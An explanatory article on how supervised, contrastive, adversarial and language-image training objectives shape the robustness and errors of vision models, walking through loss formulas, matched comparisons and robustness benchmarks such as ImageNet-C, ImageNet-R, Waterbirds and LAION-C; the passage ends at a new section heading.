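# How the training objective shapes the robustness and errors of vision models: supervised, contrastive, adversarial and language-image training

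## What are the four training objectives, and how do they differ?

The training objective of a neural network is the quantity that training minimises, so it defines what counts as a good output. Researchers who train vision models mostly choose among four objectives. In supervised training, the network predicts a label that a person gave to each image. In contrastive self-supervision, the network learns without labels to match two altered copies of the same image. Adversarial training also uses labels, but computes the loss on images whose pixels an algorithm has changed, within a fixed limit, to raise that loss as much as possible. Language-image training teaches the network to match images with their captions. Its main example is CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021.

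Networks trained in these ways can score about equally on ordinary photographs and still differ in how they handle unfamiliar images, how easily an attacker fools them and which images they get wrong. Attributing these differences to the objective is often a mistake, because networks with different objectives usually also differ in training data, design and amount of computation.

### Classifier, encoder, representation

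A network receives an image as a grid of numbers that give the strength of red, green and blue at each pixel. An image classifier turns that grid into one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. The standard training dataset is ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

Most of a classifier is its encoder, a stack of layers that converts the image into a shorter list of numbers called the representation. In ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, the representation has 2,048 entries. (The main alternative, the vision transformer, cuts the image into patches and processes them jointly.) A single linear layer after the encoder then computes each class's score by multiplying the representation by that class's weights and adding up the products.

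A representation can be thought of as a point in space. Images that the encoder treats as alike lie close together, and a linear layer can separate two classes if a flat boundary fits between their points. The four objectives differ mainly in which images they train the encoder to place close together and which far apart.

Training starts from random weights. The training program passes a batch of images through the network and computes the loss, a number that is high when the outputs are bad by the chosen standard. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this for many thousands of batches. Training corrects the network only through the loss, so it does nothing to preserve a property of an image, such as colour, that never affects the loss. If keeping a property raises the loss, training removes it.

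### Supervised training

The input is an image with its label. The network computes a score $s_k$ for every class $k$, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The loss, called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class $y$:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad L = -\log p_y$$

A network that gives the right class a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 on that image, compared with 4.6 at a probability of 0.01. The loss is therefore highest for confident errors, and it falls only when the network shifts probability from wrong classes to the right one.

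The formula does not depend on how two images with the same label differ. A poodle on a beach and a poodle on a sofa have the same correct answer, so training pulls their representations together. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reports that, in many standard settings, if training continues after the network classifies every training image correctly, variation within a class nearly vanishes from the last layer. Each training image's representation there ends up close to the average for its class.

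Whether that matters depends on the labels. ImageNet has one label for all traffic and street signs. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and compared its representations with those of the strongest ImageNet model they had. CLIP scored 14.7 points higher on a benchmark of German traffic signs. They suggest that the single label may have led the ImageNet model to discard the differences between signs. This is only a plausible guess, since CLIP had also seen far more images.

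### Contrastive self-supervision

Without labels, the training signal has to come from the images themselves. The method that most later comparisons use is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, built from parts that mostly existed already. It works as follows:

1. Take a batch of *N* images and make two randomly altered copies of each. Such a random alteration is an augmentation. SimCLR crops a random part of the image and resizes it, distorts the colours, and blurs.
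2. Pass all 2*N* copies through the encoder. A small extra network, the projection head, then turns each representation *h* into a shorter vector *z*.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the vectors, which is 1 when two of them point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
4. For each copy, compare its similarity to its twin (the positive) with its similarity to the copies of all the other images (the negatives). The loss is low when the twin stands out.

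For one positive $z^+$ and $K$ negatives $z^-_1, \dots, z^-_K$ the loss is

$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau}}{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(z,z^-_k)/\tau}}$$

where τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. This is InfoNCE, a loss from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, who point out that it is simply the cross-entropy of picking the positive sample out of a set. It has the same shape as the supervised loss, with other images standing where the classes stood. The form with one positive and *K* negatives is still in use: *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) starts from it.

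Suppose a copy has similarity 0.8 to its twin and 0.2 to each of three negatives. At temperature 0.1, the positive contributes $e^{8} \approx 2981$ and the negatives together contribute $3e^{2} \approx 22$. The loss is $-\log(2981/3003) \approx 0.007$, so further training on this example can reduce it very little. At temperature 0.5, the same similarities contribute $e^{1.6} \approx 4.95$ and $3e^{0.4} \approx 4.48$. The loss is then about 0.64, so training on this example continues to adjust the network.

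If one of the negatives is a look-alike with similarity 0.7, the loss rises from 0.007 to about 0.32 at temperature 0.1, but only from 0.64 to 0.88 at temperature 0.5. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the negatives that are hard to tell apart from the positive. Chen and colleagues tested four temperatures and found that 0.1 worked best. At 0.05 the network did better at the matching task (90.5% correct against 87.8%), but its representations were worse for classifying ImageNet (59.7% against 64.4%).

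The negatives are there for a reason. If the loss only rewarded similarity between twins, the encoder could give every image the same representation and reach a perfect score. Hénaff, Razavi and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, name this trivial solution as what the contrastive loss avoids. In the example above, an encoder that maps everything to one point has a loss of log 4, about 1.39, at any temperature. More negatives make the game harder, which is why contrastive methods tend to use large batches. With 8,192 images per batch, SimCLR has 16,382 negatives for each positive pair. (Two other label-free methods, self-distillation and masked-image training, do without negatives.)

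The choice of augmentations strongly affects what the network learns. Crops from one photograph usually share a range of colours, and Chen and colleagues showed that a colour histogram is enough to distinguish the crops of one image from those of another. A network trained with cropping as the only augmentation can therefore match crops by colour and learn little about objects. Distorting the colours prevents this, but in effect it also trains the network to ignore colour.

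So a contrastive network learns to ignore whatever the augmentations change. Chen and colleagues added random rotation to the augmentations, trained the network, and tested whether a small classifier could tell which of four rotations had been applied to an image. Using the vector *z*, on which the loss acts, the classifier was right 25.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Using *h*, the representation that the projection head turns into *z*, it was right 67.6% of the time. The projection head discards much of the information about the rotation, which is why researchers remove it after training and keep *h*.

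Some of the damage can still affect tasks that people care about. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, point out that a network trained to disregard colour can do poorly at telling red cars from yellow ones. Mirroring an image is harmless for most objects, but Lao (2026), in *Position*, notes that it can reverse the meaning of a road sign, and argues more generally that human judgement enters label-free training through the choice of augmentations and images. Although bird species differ in colour, contrastive networks trained with heavy colour distortion are popular for natural images of all kinds. *Feature Dropout* (2022) takes this as a sign that learned invariance cannot be the only reason augmentation helps.

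### Adversarial training

Adversarial training keeps the labels and usually the cross-entropy loss. What changes is the image on which the network computes it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the objective the form that most later work uses. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ over images *x* and labels *y*. Their version puts an opponent inside the average:

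$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\, \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \right]$$

The formula describes two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the change δ to an image that most raises the current network's loss. The outer problem is to adjust the weights to lower the loss on these worst-case images. Training then repeats the inner search with the updated network.

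The set $\mathcal{S}$ defines which changes the opponent may make to the image. Most commonly, each colour value may move up or down by at most a small amount ε. With ε = 4/255, each value can shift by up to four of the 256 brightness levels, which a person will hardly notice. But a 224 by 224 pixel image has about 150,000 such values, and the opponent sets each one separately, so many tiny shifts add up inside the network. In practice, the inner search follows the gradient of the loss for a few steps and finds a strong change, but this doesn't prove that the change is the strongest possible.

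Adversarial training, like augmentation, trains the network on altered images while keeping their original labels. Augmentation picks each change at random from a list that a person wrote, the same for every network, whereas adversarial training uses changes that target the network's current weaknesses.

The objective trains the network to ignore small pixel changes. If the worst-case loss on an image is close to zero, no change in $\mathcal{S}$ can fool the network on that image. The objective does not constrain how the network responds to changes outside $\mathcal{S}$. Fog, a rotated camera or a pencil drawing changes pixels by far more than ε, and only experiments can show whether training against small changes helps or hurts with these larger ones.

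### Language-image training

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Radford and colleagues trained them together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. For each batch of *N* pairs, the image encoder produces vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and the text encoder vectors $y_1, \dots, y_N$, all scaled to length one. The program computes the similarity of every image with every text, which gives a table of *N* by *N* numbers with the true pairs on the diagonal. The loss is low when each diagonal entry is the largest in its row and in its column:

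$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\,x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\,x_i\cdot y_j/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{\,x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\,x_j\cdot y_i/\tau}}\right]$$

The first term is the cross-entropy of choosing the right caption for an image, and the second is the cross-entropy of choosing the right image for a caption. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with its own caption and 32,767 wrong ones. Radford and colleagues first tried training the network to predict the caption's words. Training it to match images with whole captions was about four times as efficient as training it to predict an unordered list of the words, measured by how fast it learned to recognise ImageNet classes.

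The loss treats every other caption in the batch as wrong, even though two photographs of golden retrievers, for example, may have interchangeable captions. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) call this assumption noisy and imperfect in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*. Their variant, SigLIP, makes the same assumption but classifies each image-text pair as a match or a mismatch independently of the other pairs in the batch. It does better than the softmax version at batch sizes below about 16,000, and the gap closes at larger sizes.

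*Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues, 2022) shows that CLIP and SimCLR are nearly the same method. Both train the network to pick out a positive among negatives, but the positive is another augmented copy of the image in SimCLR and the caption in CLIP. This choice determines which images the network learns to treat as equivalent. SimCLR learns to match images that a crop and a colour shift could turn into each other, while CLIP learns to match images that people would describe in the same words.

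CLIP training therefore does little to preserve details that captions leave out. If people write "yellow taxi", colour helps to match the image to its caption and stays in the representation, although SimCLR's colour distortion would have worked against keeping it. Captions rarely mention the exact angle of the taxi or the pattern of the paving stones. The signal from language supervision also varies between datasets, even when the formula is the same, because people write captions for different purposes. The people who captioned COCO, a collection of about 120,000 photographs, were told to describe the important parts of the scene, while people who post holiday pictures on Flickr tend to add what the picture does not show. Santurkar and colleagues estimate that one COCO image-caption pair is worth about five Flickr pairs for training CLIP, measured by how useful the representations are for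 other tasks.

### Testing an encoder that has no classifier

A supervised or adversarially trained network comes with a classifier. SimCLR and CLIP produce representations, which researchers must connect to class names before they can measure accuracy. They usually do this in one of three ways.

A linear probe freezes the encoder and trains one linear layer on its representations, using labelled images from the task. Fine-tuning also uses labelled images but adjusts the weights of the whole encoder. It generally gives higher accuracy and works well with few labels. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a SimCLR ResNet-50 on 1% of ImageNet's labels, about 13 images per class, the right class was among its top five predictions 75.5% of the time, compared with 48.4% for a purely supervised network trained on the same labels.

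Fine-tuning makes it harder to tell what the original objective did, because the encoder has by then trained on two objectives. Radford and colleagues chose linear probes for this reason, arguing that fine-tuning can correct, and so hide, the failures of the earlier training.

Zero-shot classification needs no labelled images of the task, but it does need a text encoder, so CLIP can do it but SimCLR can't. The user writes a sentence for each class, typically "A photo of a {label}.", and CLIP's text encoder turns each sentence into a vector. CLIP then assigns the image to the class whose vector is most similar to the image's vector. In effect, the class vectors are the weights of a linear classifier. The wording matters because a bare class name can be ambiguous. ImageNet, for example, uses "crane" for both the bird and the machine. Using the template sentence instead of bare names raised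 CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging over 80 different templates added another 3.5.

The method of testing can change a result by more than many of the differences that researchers want to explain. Radford and colleagues report that their best CLIP model scores 76.2% on ImageNet with zero-shot classification and 85.4% when a linear classifier is fitted to ImageNet using the same encoder. Linear probes also favor some training objectives over others. *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC* (2026) compared encoders of the same design at grading gemstone clarity from very few examples. A linear probe separated the grades well using supervised and contrastive representations. A nonlinear probe extracted more information from masked-image representations than a linear one did, so a linear probe alone would have underestimated them.

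### Why only matched comparisons isolate the objective

Testing one downloaded model of each kind makes it hard to isolate the effect of the objective, because much else varies between the models. *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the training of CLIP and DINO, a popular label-free model trained by self-distillation. CLIP processed 12.8 billion training examples, counting repeats, and took about 73,000 hours of GPU time. DINO processed 384 million and took about 1,000 hours. If CLIP does better on a test, the reason may be its captions or the fact that it processed 33 times as many examples.

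Liu and colleagues retrained both from scratch with the same encoder design, the same 10 million images and the same number of passes over them. The table shows linear-probe accuracy (%) on ImageNet, ImageNetV2 (a new test set that other researchers collected the same way as the original) and Stanford Cars, whose classes are car models.

| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
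| CLIP, published | 79.5 | 68.9 | 80.8 |
| DINO, published | 76.1 | 65.5 | 61.2 |
| CLIP, matched | 65.8 | 53.0 | 74.7 |
| DINO, matched | 66.4 | 53.5 | 54.1 |

When the data are equal, CLIP's lead of 3.4 points on both ImageNet tests disappears, but its lead of about 20 points on cars stays the same. Comparing only the published models would not have shown that the first gap came from the data and the second from the captions. The matched run used 10 million images, so captions might still start to help on ImageNet at 400 million.

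Augmentation is the other major confounder, and it is easier to overlook because it is set in the training code. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) found in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* that SimCLR models held up unusually well under noise and low contrast. Supervised networks trained with SimCLR's augmentations held up just as well, so the robustness came from the augmentations rather than the contrastive objective.

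The objectives respond differently to the same augmentations. When Chen and colleagues raised the strength of colour distortion from one eighth of their standard setting to the full setting and then added blur, SimCLR's accuracy rose from 59.6% to 64.5%, while that of a supervised network with the same augmentations fell from 77.0% to 75.4%. Santurkar and colleagues instead used fewer augmentations, giving both CLIP and SimCLR only the resizing and cropping that CLIP normally uses. CLIP's average accuracy on other tasks fell by 10% and SimCLR's by 50%. Using the same recipe for every objective isolates the effect of the loss, but the recipe may suit one objective much better than another, so a careful study will report results for more than one.

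Studies that compare objectives also differ in what they hold equal. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, trained one encoder design with four objectives on one source of images and gave each the same amount of computation. Since some objectives need more computation per image, the encoders did not see the same number of images. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) equalises the number of images instead, and takes the settings for its contrastive baselines from well-tested public code without retuning them. *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (2026) fixes the number of weight updates, and notes that many methods come with an architecture made for their own objective, which makes it hard to hold the architecture constant. Each of these choices is defensible, but they may produce different rankings.

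Even then, the ranking can depend on the test. Brown and colleagues found that a CLIP-style encoder reached 73.0% on ImageNet with a linear probe, while a self-distillation encoder reached only 61.5%. But when they attached each encoder to a language model, trained the two together and tested them on questions about images, the self-distillation encoder scored slightly higher, at 49.3% against 47.5%.

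Some differences between CLIP and SimCLR remain whatever the training budget. CLIP needs a text network for its captions, so its two encoders cannot share weights as SimCLR's do. In the versions that Santurkar and colleagues compared, CLIP also had half as many negatives per batch, and each image normally had one fixed caption, whereas SimCLR drew a new augmented copy of the image every time. They reduced this last difference on COCO, which has five captions per image, by drawing one of the five at random. That change alone raised CLIP's average accuracy on other tasks from 57.5% to 61.3%, compared with 56.0% for SimCLR. Most of CLIP's final advantage in that comparison therefore came from how training used the captions, with the loss function unchanged.

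## How is the robustness of a vision model tested?

A robustness test compares a model's accuracy on ordinary images with its accuracy on harder ones. Researchers get the harder images in four main ways. They add noise or fog to existing photographs with software, collect new photographs or drawings, show objects against misleading backgrounds, or run an algorithm that searches for pixel changes that cause the model to make mistakes. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so describing it as robust without naming the test is not very informative.

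### Corruption and deliberate attack

The standard test of robustness to synthetic corruption is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took ImageNet's validation images, 50,000 labelled photographs that researchers keep out of training, and applied 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths each. The corruptions imitate camera noise, blur, bad weather and digital damage such as JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions, since the test should measure how well a network performs on corruptions it has not seen in training.

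Fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does, so the benchmark scores each corruption relative to AlexNet, an early network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is a network's error rate on corruption *c* at strength *s*, its corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error. ResNet-50 scored 76.7%, so it made roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images. On clean images it made only 55% as many (23.9% against 43.5%), so its advantage was much smaller under corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed the score after subtracting each network's clean error, and found almost no progress from AlexNet to the ResNets.

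ImageNet-C averages over damage that is the same for every network. An attack looks for the worst case for one particular network. Adversarial robustness is the share of test images that the network *f* classifies correctly under every change δ in the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\left[\,f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for all } \delta\in\mathcal{S}\,\right]$$

Researchers estimate this share with a gradient search like the one inside adversarial training, counting the images on which the search fails. A better search might succeed on some of those images, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the true one. In practice, new attacks have often quickly defeated new defences. The figure also depends on the limit ε, so a result at 0.5/255 can't be assumed to hold at 4/255.

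*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) notes that a network can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to adversarial attack. If one noise pattern in a billion changes the network's answer, random trials will almost never find it, but a gradient search may.

### New photographs, drawings and sketches

Natural-shift tests use images that nobody altered for the test. Five of them recur in comparisons of training objectives:

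- ImageNetV2. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the original collection process as closely as they could. They used the same website, a similar upload period and the same labelling instructions. Accuracy on the 10,000 new images was 11 to 14 points lower.
- ImageNet-R. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ResNet-50's error rate was 7.9% on ordinary photographs of those classes and 63.9% on the renditions.
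- ImageNet-Sketch. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, searched the web for black-and-white images with the query "sketch of" and a class name. The set has 50 sketches for each of the 1,000 classes, and AlexNet classified 12% of them correctly.
- ObjectNet. Crowd workers supplied the photographs, and *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes how its makers controlled the background, the object's rotation and the viewpoint. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet.
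- ImageNet-A. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, gathered 7,500 unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong.

The drop on ImageNetV2 surprised people because the new test set was supposed to match the original. Recht and colleagues found that they could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images, so small decisions in selecting images have a large effect. Hendrycks and colleagues, in their paper on ImageNet-R, cite a later estimate that the drop is only 3.6% after correcting for statistical bias in how the new set was built.

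The problem with ImageNet-A is that its images are hardest for networks like the ResNet-50 used to filter them. To find dragonflies, for example, the dataset's makers downloaded 81,413 pictures, of which 8,925 passed the ResNet-50 filter. A second filter for variety left 1,452, and they picked 80 by hand. They estimate that people get about 90% of the final test set right, while DenseNet-121, which played no part in the filtering, gets about 2%. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. A supervised ResNet-50 is therefore at a disadvantage when researchers use this test to compare it with a ResNet-50 trained on another objective.

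### Misleading backgrounds

A network can learn to recognise cows by the pasture they stand in, and ordinary test images will not reveal this because most cows in them also stand in pastures. Waterbirds is a small dataset designed to test whether a network relies on such spurious correlations. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or land. The network must classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind appears equally often on both backgrounds.

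The usual score is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the network classifies least accurately. A ResNet-50 with standard training reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. The average is still high because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set, and waterbirds on land make up about 1% of that set.

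The experiment also compares training to minimise the average loss with training to minimise the worst group's loss, using the same data. With a strong penalty on large weights, worst-group accuracy was 21.3% under the first objective and 84.6% under the second, while average accuracy was about 96% for both. The worst-group objective requires a group label for each training image.

Waterbirds is still used, though a good score on it may not generalize. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods fell notably when the mix of species within the minority group changed.

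### Effective robustness

Suppose one model classifies more sketches correctly than another. It may be more robust, or it may just be the better classifier on images of every kind. Recht and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on ImageNet predicts its accuracy on ImageNetV2 very well:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} \approx 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%$$

The drop in accuracy has the same problem as the raw score. Because the line's slope is above 1, more accurate models drop less. AlexNet lost 12.5 points and the most accurate network lost 10.7, though both lie close to the same line.

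Taori and colleagues therefore measure how far a model lies above the line, and call this its effective robustness ρ:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the ordinary test set and $\text{acc}_2$ accuracy under shift. The baseline β(*x*) is the accuracy under shift that one would expect from a standard model with ordinary accuracy *x*. They tested 204 models and fitted β to the 78 that had trained on ImageNet alone without any technique for improving robustness. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) writes the baseline out as a straight line on the logit scale:

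$$\text{logit}(\beta(x)) = w\,\text{logit}(x) + b, \qquad \text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. At 80% accuracy, a model gives four right answers for every wrong one, so its logit is ln 4, or 1.39. Using logits keeps the predicted accuracy between 0 and 100%, whereas Recht and colleagues' line would predict a negative accuracy for any model below 18% on ImageNet.

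Suppose the fit gives *w* = 1 and *b* = −0.98. Subtracting 0.98 from the logarithm of the odds multiplies the odds by 0.375.

| | Ordinary accuracy | Odds | Expected odds under shift | Expected accuracy | Actual accuracy | ρ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 4.00 | 1.50 | 60.0% | 60% | 0 |
| Model B | 70% | 2.33 | 0.875 | 46.7% | 60% | +13.3 |

The two models are equally accurate on the shifted images. Model A's accuracy on them is what its accuracy on ordinary images predicts, while model B's is much higher than predicted, which suggests that something in model B's training helps specifically with the shift.

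A high effective robustness, ρ, does not make a model useful, because a technique can raise ρ by lowering ordinary accuracy, which also lowers the accuracy expected under shift. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, the change in accuracy under shift compared with the same model without the technique. One of their tests takes short runs of nearly identical video frames and scores each model on the frame it handles worst. On this test, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. They did better than expected from their low ordinary accuracy, but still got fewer frames right than comparable models without adversarial training.

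The baseline has limits too:

- Models trained on other data. ImageNet test images resemble the training data of an ImageNet model, but they are already a shift for a model trained on something else. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* therefore calls the usual measure "single-ID" (one in-distribution test set), and fits separate lines for models trained on ImageNet and on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million web images.
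- Weak models. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that the line predicts low-accuracy models fairly well on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, but less well on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.
- The choice of scale. The logit fits ImageNet results slightly better than the probit, a similar curve ($R^2$ of 0.996 against 0.995 in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021)). But *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) shows that two straight pieces on the ordinary scale fit about as well as the probit, so a good fit is weak evidence of any underlying law.

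### Does robustness on one test carry over to another?

Taori and colleagues asked whether synthetic tests, which are easy to create, could substitute for natural ones. Across the nonstandard models in their collection, effective robustness to corruption correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (r = 0.24). For attacks, the correlation was close to zero (r = −0.05). They concluded that techniques that help with synthetic changes mostly do little for natural ones.

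Hendrycks and colleagues dispute this in their ImageNet-R paper. They trained a ResNet-50 with two elaborate augmentations, one of which distorts each image by passing it through a deliberately damaged image-processing network. The error rate on ImageNet-R fell from 63.9% to 53.2%. Taori and colleagues accept the result, and credit the combination with 11.2 points of effective robustness on that test. The two groups disagree about how far the improvement generalises, and another of Hendrycks and colleagues' results gives reason for caution. When they tested networks on photographs of shop fronts, error rates roughly doubled if the shops were in France instead of North America, and no augmentation helped much. Augmentations that disrupt texture seem to help when the shift changes texture.

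A single model can be robust to natural shifts but not to artificial ones. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (2022) counts a classifier as robust if it scores at least 75% on ImageNet and keeps at least 90% of that accuracy under shift. A large CLIP model kept 94% of its ImageNet accuracy on natural shifts, which meets the standard, but only 68% on artificial ones.

### Testing people on the same images

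Even people may misclassify some noisy or stylised images, so it helps to know how well they do. For their benchmark, model-vs-human, Geirhos and colleagues collected 85,120 answers from 90 observers on 17 datasets. Twelve of the datasets contain photographs degraded in steps, for instance by adding noise or reducing contrast. The other five consist of sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, images repainted in the style of a painting, and images whose shape and texture belong to different classes.

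Observers sat in a darkened room and saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patterned mask. They then chose one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair or airplane. The mask limits processing in the brain after the first pass, which makes the comparison fairer to networks that process an image only once. The human scores therefore reflect what people see at a glance. ImageNet models choose among 1,000 classes, so the benchmark maps those classes onto the 16 categories.

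Several people saw exactly the same images. The benchmark can therefore compare which images people and models get wrong, using error consistency (κ), as well as how many. Geirhos and colleagues ran it on 52 models:

| Kind of model | Number |
|---|---|
| Standard supervised convolutional networks | 24 |
| Self-supervised | 8 |
| Supervised on larger datasets (BiT) | 6 |
| Adversarially trained | 5 |
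| Vision transformers | 5 |
| Partly supervised on very large datasets (SWSL, Noisy Student) | 3 |
| CLIP | 1 |

The collection provides better evidence about some objectives than others. The five adversarially trained models all use ResNet-50 and differ in how strongly they were trained against attacks, so a trend among them probably reflects the objective. Only one model used language-image training, and it had also seen far more images than most of the others. The best models matched or beat the human observers' accuracy on most of the 17 datasets.

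### A harder test for models trained on web images

Whether a test is "out of distribution" depends on the training set. Fog and heavy JPEG compression were new to a network trained only on ImageNet, but not to one trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, where blurred, noisy and badly compressed images are common. Web collections also contain many drawings, which ImageNet's annotators were told to leave out. A high score on ImageNet-C or ImageNet-R may therefore come from training on similar images, and CLIP's training data may overlap with several of the standard tests.

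Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) built *LAION-C* to get around this. The name refers to LAION, a public collection of web images with captions, though the test images themselves come from ImageNet's validation set. Li and colleagues chose 273 images for each of 16 broad classes and applied six artificial distortions at five strengths, which gives 131,040 test images:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with a small picture of similar average colour.
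- Glitched shifts strips of the image sideways and pulls the colour channels apart.
- Vertical lines redraws the image as short, bent strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers it with circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small patches from other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

To check that these images are unfamiliar, Li and colleagues computed FID, a distance between the statistics of an encoder's features for two image collections. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. The encoder was a CLIP model, so the distances measure differences in how a network of the kind being tested represents the images. The larger distance is evidence that LAION-C's images are less familiar than ImageNet-C's, but LAION may still contain a few similar pictures.

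A test can also be hard because the distortion has destroyed the information needed to answer. To check for this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP-trained vision transformer, ViT-H, on more than 336,000 training images with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose sharply on five of them. On the sixth, the checkerboard, accuracy was already 88.2% and rose to 97.8%. Most of the images therefore still contain enough information to classify them. At the highest strength of stickers, however, even the fine-tuned model classified only 14.3% of images correctly, compared with about 6% for guessing.

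They tested 58 models and 19 people, who gave 11,400 answers in a laboratory. The participants saw each image for 2.5 seconds, more than ten times as long as in model-vs-human, and earned a bonus for high accuracy. The table shows accuracy (%) averaged over the five strengths. "Best model" means the most accurate on that distortion among the 18 models with itemised scores, without any training on the distortions.

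| Distortion | ResNet-50 | Best model | Average person | Best person | ViT-H | ViT-H, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0 | 53.6 | 50.8 | 58.0 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Glitched | 20.8 | 78.2 | 71.0 | 78.7 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Vertical lines | 18.8 | 58.2 | 43.6 | 55.3 | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 21.2 | 81.0 | 34.3 | 40.4 | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 7.0 | 53.4 | 29.1 | 35.7 | 24.6 | 67.4 |
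| Luminance checkerboard | 23.4 | 98.6 | 53.1 | 63.4 | 88.2 | 97.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best human observers. The top model averaged 67.5% over all six distortions, compared with 55.2% for the best observers. Two multimodal chat models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, averaged 54.1% and 50.2%. The models' lead comes almost entirely from shapes, stickers and the checkerboard. On the other three distortions, the best person and the best model score within five points of each other, and people beat every model on the strongest version of vertical lines.

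Some of that lead may come from recognising the background rather than the object. At the highest strength, stickers cover about 92% of the object and shapes about 93%. Li and colleagues suspect that models then use what remains of the background, such as water around a boat. The models' errors also agreed only loosely with people's, with κ no higher than about 0.45.

LAION-C separates models that score similarly on ImageNet-C, where scores have levelled off near the top. The two tests rank 40 strong models in noticeably different orders (a rank correlation of 0.66, where 1 would mean the same order). But LAION-C was not designed to isolate the training objective. The two highest-scoring models began with masked-image training and then trained on ImageNet labels. Among the smaller vision transformers, one trained only on labels scored 47.1% and one that started with CLIP training on LAION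 scored 36.4%. The CLIP-trained model also cuts images into patches twice as wide, so this gap cannot be attributed to the objective either.

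## Does contrastive training without labels make a model more robust?

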